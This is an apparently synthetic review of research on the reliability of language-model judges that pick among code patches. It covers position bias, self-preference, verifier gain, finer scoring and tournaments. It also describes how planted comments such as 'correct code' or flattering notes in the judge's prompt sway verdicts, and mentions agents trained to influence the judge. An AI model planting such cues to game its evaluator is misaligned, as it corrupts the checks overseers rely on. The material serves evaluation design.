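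The prompts in this study told the judges to avoid position bias and to ignore answer length, but large order effects remained. The study did not test a prompt without the instruction about position bias, so it is unclear whether that instruction helped.

Pointwise judging, which scores answers one at a time, avoids order effects, but the scores can still be inaccurate. The study's two pointwise reward models agreed with developers on 46% to 61% of pairs.

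### Names, comments and length

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether judges change their verdict on a program when only its appearance changes. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong solution to each. They removed all comments from these 2,000 programs, then changed their appearance in six ways. Six judges from 2024 and early 2025 read one program at a time and decided whether it was correct.

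The table shows, in percentage points, how the changes affected two of the judges on Python programs. Before any change, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct programs and 36.9% of the wrong ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 64.2% and 19.3%.

| Change | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | Claude: correct accepted | Claude: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment saying "correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
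| Comment implying an expert author | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
| Comments misdescribing the task | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Comment implying a novice author | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| One unused function added | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

The two largest effects came from comments. Every judge accepted programs more often when a comment said they were correct, and Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance of correct Python programs rose by 34 points. Comments describing the wrong task lowered acceptance, by 26.7 points for GPT-4o on correct Java programs. Such comments don't stop a program from working, though a human reviewer might fairly object to them.

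If every candidate has the same comment, the effect on selection may be small, because their chances of acceptance all move in the same direction. The danger is a comment on only one candidate. The earlier formula for turning acceptance rates into pair accuracy predicts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the correct Python program about 72% of the time when neither program has a comment, and about 65% when only the wrong one has the comment "correct code". For Llama 3.1 70B, the predicted accuracy drops from 66% to 54%.

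Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Moon and colleagues used for their follow-up tests in Python, also accepted longer code more often. Adding eight unused functions raised its acceptance of correct programs from 80% to 89%, and of wrong programs from 37% to 53%. Random variable names of two or more letters also raised acceptance, and longer names raised it more. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the judges, perhaps because the extra length raised acceptance while the pointless code lowered it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity, since adding functions increases both.

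Larger models were not reliably more robust. Comments misdescribing the task shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases and assess the program against them helped only partly. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Asking for tests also lowered accuracy on the unchanged programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

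None of these judges was a thinking model, so the effects may differ in size for the judges of late 2026. Agents' closing messages had little effect on Li's newer judges, but the agents had not written those messages to mislead.

### Notes in the judge's prompt

Cues outside the code can have even larger effects. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) left the programs in CodeJudgeBench unchanged and added short notes about the two candidates to the judge's prompt. One note said that the first candidate "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and that the second was hesitant and somewhat negative. Others described the first candidate as a refined revision, as more detailed, or as popular with developers. The wording of each note stayed the same whether the correct program came first or second.

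The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on code generation. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the judge repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again.

| Note about the first candidate | Accuracy, correct first | Accuracy, correct second | Average | Same verdict on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% | 86.1% |
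| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% | 77.4% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% | 65.9% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first candidate about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The note about detail made the judge more likely to choose the second candidate. Claiming that an answer was long therefore had the opposite effect to the extra code in Moon and colleagues' study, although the two studies used different judges and tasks.

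The averages over both orders hardly change, because this judge was already performing close to chance. They don't show that a single sentence now decides most of the verdicts.

The effects were smaller for Qwen3-4B. The note about tone raised its accuracy on code generation from 67.5% to 76.4% when the correct program came first, and lowered it from 75.4% to 66.9% when the correct program came second. But this model gave a valid verdict on only 44% of the items across all tasks, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

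Zhao and colleagues also tested an unspecified GPT model, but only with the correct answer in the first slot. The note about tone raised its accuracy on code generation from 80.0% to 88.9%. This gain could reflect either better judging or a stronger preference for the first slot.

Some of the notes, such as "refined revision edited for correctness", would be legitimate evidence if they were true, so it is not entirely unreasonable for a judge to give them weight. A selector should therefore keep such notes out of the prompt unless it has verified them.

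### A biased judge can be perfectly repeatable

Noise makes a judge's verdicts vary on the same prompt, while bias pushes them in a particular direction for an irrelevant reason. A judge that always chose the candidate listed first would be biased but have no noise.

Zhao and colleagues' results show why repeatability is a poor test of quality. The note about tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's agreement with itself from 58.6% to 86.1%. A judge that ignored the answers and randomly picked the first one 92% of the time would agree with itself on about 85% of pairs, so most of Qwen's new consistency could come from position alone. The GPT model shows the same pattern on test writing. When a note credited the first answer with "rich formatting and engaging trivia", the model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0%, while its agreement with itself rose from 69.9% to 81.6%.

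The flip rate can't distinguish position bias from noise either, because a very noisy judge also changes its verdict when the candidates swap places. A developer can tell them apart by running the judge several times in each order. The cause is position bias if the verdict changes mainly when the order changes, and noise if it changes just as often when the order stays the same. Repeated votes can reduce noise, but if they all use the same order, they make a position-biased verdict look more certain.

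### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, made this separation for the wording of the judge's instructions. They gave 25 judges 880 items unrelated to code, each with two versions of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also answered the same version twice. The drop in consistency from rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings.

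| Task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. The researchers treated losses below 2 points as unimportant. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses on the first two tasks clearly exceeded that threshold.

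Much of the instability in the coherence ratings came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

The tasks most like a selector's involve choosing between two texts, and these had the smallest losses. When candidates are tied or one point apart, a new wording that raised the scores of only some of them could still change the winner. The study does not measure how often this happens, and its items are not code.

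Noise can also hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated coherence through a direct call, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% across wordings, a drop of 20.6 points. Inside an agent system that sent it items in batches of 50, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. Its verdicts were less stable on both measures in the agent system, even though the smaller drop makes it look less sensitive to wording there. Developers should therefore test a judge in the system where it will run, and report its agreement both on identical prompts and across wordings.

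### Should a selector remove comments?

Four of Moon and colleagues' six changes consist only of comments, so removing comments before the judge reads the code would undo them. The selector could still submit the original patch. Removing comments would not help with misleading variable names or unused code.

Comments can also carry useful information, such as why a program treats an empty list as a special case. Removing them lowered accuracy by about one point on average in CodeJudgeBench, but the effect depended on the judge. RM-R1-14B lost 3.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.6, while Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.3. The effect also depended on which model wrote the code. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.6 points on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

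The one-point loss from removing comments is small compared with the effect of a planted "correct code" comment, but ordinary candidates rarely contain such a comment. Removing comments makes most sense when the agent has an incentive to influence the judge, for instance because its training rewarded it for winning the vote. Otherwise, a developer can run the judge with and without comments on tasks with known answers and keep the version that picks a correct candidate more often.

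## Do judges favour their own outputs?

A judge can also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Early studies reported large effects, but later ones with better controls suggest that much of the apparent bias has other causes. Self-preference can distort a selector's choice when the candidates come from several models, including the judge. If they all come from the judge's own model, self-preference cannot favour one model over another, but the judge may overlook errors it made when writing them.

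### Why a judge might pick its own answer

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival model's and picks its own. There are three possible explanations:

- The judge's answer is better, so the choice is right.
- The judge's answer is worse, but the judge favours it because it is the judge's own, or reads like it.
- The judge's answer is worse, but the problem is too hard for the judge to tell. It would have made the same mistake if another model had written that answer.

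Only the second is self-preference, so researchers have to rule out the other two to measure it. Suppose a judge got 100 problems wrong that a rival got right, and it picks its own answer over the rival's on 40 of them. If the judge also picks a third model's wrong answers over the rival's on 35 of the 100, only five of the 40 mistakes can be attributed to self-preference.

### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight older models with human voters on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voters on 94.5% of pairs when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point difference was the largest of the eight. For three models the difference was negative, meaning they tended to undervalue their own answers.

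This measure does not fully rule out the other explanations. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so the few pairs it lost may have been unusually close or hard to judge.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour text they find predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model would have been likely to write the same words. Most of the six open models they tested favoured answers with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. At similar perplexity, most were about as likely to pick another model's answer as their own. Judges may therefore favour their own text mainly because it is familiar. The researchers could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

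Judges also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open models (a family is a series from one developer, such as Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5). No judge saw its own answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. The judges also assigned about twice as much probability per word to text from their own family as to text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this correlation does not prove that familiarity causes the effect.

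### Legitimate and harmful preference

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether a vote was deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short Python programming tasks.

Strong models picked their own answers more often than weak ones did, mostly because those answers were right. On maths problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were correct. Models that wrote better code also judged code better, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two abilities.

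When its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time on maths and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. On code, large models did so roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

These results are compatible because when only one of two models is right, it is usually the stronger one. Suppose a judge and a rival model attempt 100 problems, each solved by only one of them, and the judge solves 90. It votes for its own answer on 88 of those 90 and on eight of the ten it got wrong. Then 88 of its 96 votes for itself (92%) are correct, but it votes for the rival on only two of the ten problems that the rival solved.

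### Comparing the judge with a stand-in

The 86% could still reflect hard problems rather than self-preference, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating several earlier experiments with an extra step. On problems that the judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and had the judge compare that with the same correct answer as before. They measured self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer, minus the probability that it votes for the other model's.

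The table gives the results for six of the 11 judges on short Python programs.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong program | Votes for a stand-in's wrong program | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8% | 31.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | 0.5 points |
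| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 points |

Across all 11 judges, the average probability was about 33% for the judge's own wrong program and 28% for the stand-in's. Most of these errors therefore had nothing to do with who wrote the program. Seven of the judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own programs, so the difference of four or five percentage points was not just noise.

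Across all tasks, Roytburg and colleagues report that the stand-in explains 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. This figure averages percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge chose the stand-in's answers more often than its own. Those cases raise the average, so the remainder is larger than 10.4% in others. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time and for the stand-in's 34% of the time, so more than a third of the apparent bias remained. That result comes from only 20 problems, but larger models tended to have larger remainders on other tasks too.

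The stand-in is an imperfect match because its wrong answer and the judge's may not be equally convincing. Using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge produced similar but less precise results.

The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, especially if the reasoning was long. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stand-in as a baseline, found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they reasoned first. Reasoning may help mainly by making judges more accurate about all models' answers.

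### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen each one.

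Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher ratings on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but self-preference was not significant in another analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ between them.

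Judges rated a set 0.43 points higher when the prompt described it as "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed the same set to "another language model". The effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. In a second test, on research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

A selector should therefore not tell the judge which candidates are the judge's own. As with comments in code, a label that every candidate shares may hardly change the ranking, but it could still matter if the selector discards candidates that score below a fixed threshold.

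### Newer models and medical answers

Chae and colleagues' blind test may have found no effect because story elements chosen from a list lack the style that makes a judge's own text familiar. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found clear effects in written answers by recent models. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which answer.

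To control for quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 2.94 places and Qwen3.8 27B by only 0.32.

Counting how often a judge ranks its own answers above others would have been a misleading measure of bias, because those answers may be good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also rated its answers highly, so it placed them only 0.97 places higher than they did. Scores can also mislead, because a judge may give its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

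Showing judges the names of the models that wrote the answers reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the 200 questions used for this test. This is consistent with the effect of the "your own selection" label, because a model's name helps a judge identify its own answer only if the judge knows its own name.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-preference is almost entirely a measurement error, but the two methods measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied who wrote the wrong answer, whereas Ansari and colleagues had different judges assess the same answer. Ansari and colleagues' measure therefore includes differences in taste. A model that favours detailed medical answers will write them and also rank them highly, which is not necessarily an error. Doctors had not yet finished assessing the answers, so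 it is unclear whether the judges or their peers were more accurate.

### Does this happen with code?

The best evidence on blind judging of code comes from *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), which used short Python tasks and found one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose Claude's in 63.4%. DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's solution over its own in 64.2%.

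Much of this 11.8-point gap arose because Claude favoured documented code, even when it judged pairs of solutions written by two other models. Its own solutions usually included a description of what the function does. After the researchers removed comments, descriptions and type labels and gave the variables neutral names, the gap disappeared (−1.1 points). GPT-5 showed no self-preference against DeepSeek-V3 even on the original code.

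The preference may also have done little harm. In about 90% of the pairs, Claude's and DeepSeek's solutions either both passed the tests or both failed, so the choice between them didn't affect correctness.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own code either. When asked whether they had written a given program, they were right between 49% and 58% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

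Restyling also reduces self-preference in ordinary text. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference by comparing a judge's votes with those of three other models. When a separate model rewrote all the answers in one style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found no self-preference when GPT-OSS-120b judged summaries of similar length, though the test could have missed a small effect.

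When a selector chooses among patches by several models, self-preference is a reason to prefer a judge that wrote none of them, but the judge's accuracy also matters. In Kudum and colleagues' tests on real patches, the best judge picked the correct patch 19 points more often than the worst. A strong judge with a slight self-preference could easily do better than a weaker neutral one.

### Verifier gain

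Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied how much a model improves results when it checks answers instead of comparing them. The model that writes an answer is the solver, and the model that accepts or rejects it is the verifier. The solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier:

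gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a

Here a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers instead, it lets through 28 of them, and the gain falls to 6 points:

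| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 22 points |
| 50% | 73% | 13 points |
| 70% | 66% | 6 points |
| 90% | 60% | 0 points |

In the last row, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so it is useless. For comparison, with a solver that is right 60% of the time, the median error rates Li measured on patches would give a gain of about 14 points for GPT-6 Sol and 6 points for GPT-5 mini.

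Verifier gain can overstate how much a verifier helps, for the same reason that an overall correlation can. In the earlier example of an easy bug and a hard one, a verifier that accepted every patch for the easy bug and none for the hard one would have a gain of 40 points (90% minus 50%), but it would not help find a better patch for either bug. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the actual improvement well. It is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but it does not replace measuring recovery.

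### Checking one's own family

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, none of which involved writing code. Verifiers helped most when they checked answers from other model families, less when they checked answers from their own family, and least when they checked their own answers. Gains were largest in maths and logic.

Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, which would leave fewer errors for a second check by the same model to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's,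 but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A verifier also accepted more wrong answers from a different solver model when the two models' own solutions were more alike. Among models from different families, greater similarity went with lower gains.

The averages probably exaggerate the benefit of switching families, because they do not keep the solver fixed. When a strong model checks itself, it has to find a strong solver's errors, which may be hard for any verifier to spot. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker. Weaker solvers also have more room to improve, since a solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. An operator who has already chosen an agent needs to know which verifier works best on that agent's outputs, which these averages do not show directly.

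Using a different model to check answers can also seem to help only because that model is a stronger verifier. *PROVE* (2026), a method for detecting false answers about medical images, scored 0.821 when a different model did the checking and 0.726 with self-checking (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The different model was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 even on its own answers, while the other models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4's strength as a verifier.

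Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had the same problem with reviews of code and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 files containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models. Because the errors were planted, they were also not necessarily ones Claude would make.

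### When one model writes every candidate

Many agent systems use the same model to write and judge all the candidates. The judge then sees no other model's work, and any general leniency towards its own applies to every candidate. Results on self-preference are therefore little help in predicting which candidate it will choose.

Lu and colleagues' results are more relevant, because a judge can only choose well if it recognises its own model's errors. If an agent often misreads a bug report and the same model then judges the patches, it may repeat the misreading and score the wrong patches highest. Familiarity could make this worse, because patches containing a mistake the model tends to make may also be the most predictable to it. None of these studies tested this directly on patches.

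There is evidence that an agent's work and its checks can share errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by coding agents to write programs that simulate physical structures. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unchecked assumption or error, so the calculations could not expose it.

The earlier comparison of three patch selectors, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, gives mixed evidence. Trae's selector recovered less on Claude's own patches than on the other two models' patches, as we would expect if Claude misses the kinds of errors it makes. But DEI and Augment recovered more on Claude's patches than on Gemini's. Claude also wrote the best patches on average, so its wrong ones may have been harder to spot.

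A judge can still be useful when it uses the same model as the agent. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons, which also apply to patches. The judge sees alternatives that no single attempt considered, so if two patches handle an empty list differently, it can look up which behaviour the project expects. It can also check one claim at a time instead of solving the whole task, and it may find evidence in the repository that the agent missed. These advantages are greatest when the candidates disagree, because comparing them will not reveal a wrong assumption they all share.

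An operator can test whether a different model would judge better by giving both judges the same candidates, on tasks with known answers, and comparing their recovery. To find out whether shared errors explain any difference, the operator also needs to run both judges on another agent's patches. If the outside judge leads by the same margin there, it is probably just the stronger judge.

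## Do finer scores, repeated votes and more judges help?

An operator can try to get better choices from the current judge by asking for finer scores or repeating the question, or can add other judges to form a panel. Finer scores and repeated votes bring modest gains, mainly by removing ties and random variation. A panel usually adds less than its size suggests, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

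### Averaging over all the possible scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. An ordinary score keeps only the written token, so a patch gets the same 5 out of 5 whether the judge gave the 5 nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than the 4. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (July 2026) also uses the probabilities. The judge sees a task and two trajectories, and rates both on a 20-level scale. The selector then calculates each trajectory's score by averaging all 20 levels, weighted by their probabilities.

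Suppose a judge gives one patch a 60% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. It gives another patch chances of 55%, 25% and 20% for the same scores. An ordinary judge would most likely give both patches a 5, but the weighted averages are 4.5 and 4.35, so the first patch ranks higher.

The full formula also averages over repeated evaluations and over several criteria:

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) × φ(v_g)

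Here x is the task and τ (tau) is the trajectory. The innermost sum runs over the score levels, where p is the probability of level v_g and φ (phi) converts that level to a number. The other two sums run over K repeated evaluations and C criteria. For code, the three criteria are that the trajectory meets all the task's requirements, the final output matches what the task expects, and the logs contain no signs of failure. All three concern correctness, so a patch doesn't score higher for being small.

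The paper tests each part of the formula on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The table shows how often it gave the successful attempt the higher score.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
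| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains do not add up to about 10 points, because the first two rows appear to reach the same setup, with 20 score levels and 16 evaluations, from different starting points.

### A case where the coarse score hid the answer

In one Terminal-Bench task, query-optimize, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The judge compared two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. In the failed one, it gave up on the original query and made a copy of the database with added indexes, which speed up searches. It then took its reference output from the copy, so it never checked the new query against the original on the real database.

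Gemini 2.5 Flash usually noticed this flaw in its written reasoning but described the difference in mild terms. The paper reports 100 evaluations with each scoring method:

| Scoring method | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would give the right answer about 56 times out of 100, so the finer scores did help here. But they also turned some ties into mistakes, with the finest scoring preferring the failed attempt 23 times when the ordinary judge never did.

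### How much of the gain comes from ties?

Across many pairs, finer scores help less than the paper's results suggest. The paper counts a comparison as correct only if the successful attempt scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as an error, even though a coin flip would pick the successful attempt in about half of the ties.

One of the paper's tests shows how much this matters. Some models, including GPT-5.5, do not provide their token probabilities, so GPT-5.5 wrote its reasoning about each pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash read that reasoning and supplied the probabilities. The table compares this method with GPT-5.5's ordinary scores from 1 to 10. The fourth column counts half of the ordinary scores' ties as correct.

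| Evaluations | Ordinary scores | Ties | Ordinary scores, ties broken at random | Finer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

When ties are broken at random, the ordinary scores do as well as the finer ones and don't need a second model. Repetition also helps less than it first appears to. Using 16 evaluations improves the adjusted figure by only about one point.

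Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone are similar. Its ordinary scores, averaged over 16 evaluations, were about as accurate as a single evaluation with finer scores (74.7%), but they still tied on 5.5% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would raise their accuracy to about 77.5%, the same as the finer scores reached with 16 evaluations. Finer scores are therefore most useful when a judge often gives tied scores and the operator can make only a few calls.

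### Tournaments

With more than two candidates, a selector that compares pairs also needs a rule for combining the results. A knockout uses few comparisons, but one wrong comparison can eliminate a correct patch. If only one of eight patches is correct and the judge is right 80% of the time, that patch survives all three rounds about 51% of the time (0.8³).

A round robin compares every pair of candidates, so a correct patch can lose once and still win overall. Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse a version in which the judge votes several times on each pair, the majority decides that pair, and the candidate that wins the most pairs wins overall. However, the number of comparisons rises quickly, since 20 candidates form 190 pairs.

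*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a cheaper "pivot tournament", which concentrates on the strongest candidates:

1. Ring pass. The selector arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with the next. Every candidate takes part in two comparisons, once in the first position and once in the second, so a constant preference for one position cancels out on average.
2. Choice of pivots. The candidates with the best average results become the pivots.
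3. Pivot rounds. The selector compares every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another, skipping any pairs from the ring pass.
4. Final choice. The candidate with the best average over all its comparisons wins.

With 20 candidates and three pivots, this takes at most 74 comparisons. With three candidates, the ring pass already covers every pair, so the tournament is the same as a round robin.

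A comparison does not produce a simple win or loss. The selector rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then credits candidate i with this share of a win over candidate j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

The scores differ by at most 1, so even the clearest victory counts as only 0.73 of a win. A narrow result therefore has little influence, and several clear results can outweigh it.

The protection against position bias may not extend to the pivot rounds. The paper's pseudocode lists the pivot second whenever it is compared with another candidate, and has no step that swaps them. If the prompt follows that order, a judge biased toward the second position would favour the pivots.

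The paper also tested the tournament on 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task:

| Method | Total comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 52.6% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Round robin | 13,111 | 67.4% |

One pivot achieved 89% of the round robin's gain with a fifth of the comparisons. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is less than two tasks out of 89, so these results give little reason to use more pivots.

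### How many more tasks does it solve?

In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 20 score levels, three criteria and eight repeats. For Terminal-Bench, it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. For SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5.

A separate team, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), also tested the method in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, using four repeats instead of eight on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems. In each test, one model wrote five programs per problem and also judged them. The table uses their baseline, the first program, in place of random choice.

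| Benchmark | Judge | Random choice | Selector | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma 4 31B | 83.2% | 87.6% | 88.9% | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 32% |

On Terminal-Bench, the selector gained about three tasks out of a possible eight, so the estimate of its recovery is very uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's patch would have solved 76.8% of the tasks. The selector solved seven more of the 500 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

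Gemma's high recovery is the most encouraging result and shows that a model can choose well among its own programs. But the judges in that study also received compilation results and the problems' public tests, so the gain may not come from reading the code alone. On two easier sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP, the selector's effect ranged from one fewer problem solved to four more.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the finer scores, but a comparison on SWE-bench Lite comes closer. The base model solved 23.5% of tasks, an ordinary pointwise judge raised this to 29.7%, and finer scores combined with a tournament raised it to 33.0%. Ordinary judging could therefore provide about two-thirds of the gain, and some of the rest may come from the tournament's comparison of patches in pairs.

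The method also uses many calls. For each SWE-bench task, three pairs, three criteria and eight repeats come to 72 evaluations. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's runs on LiveCodeBench, choosing a program took about four times as long as writing all five. (They did not run this as a controlled speed test.)

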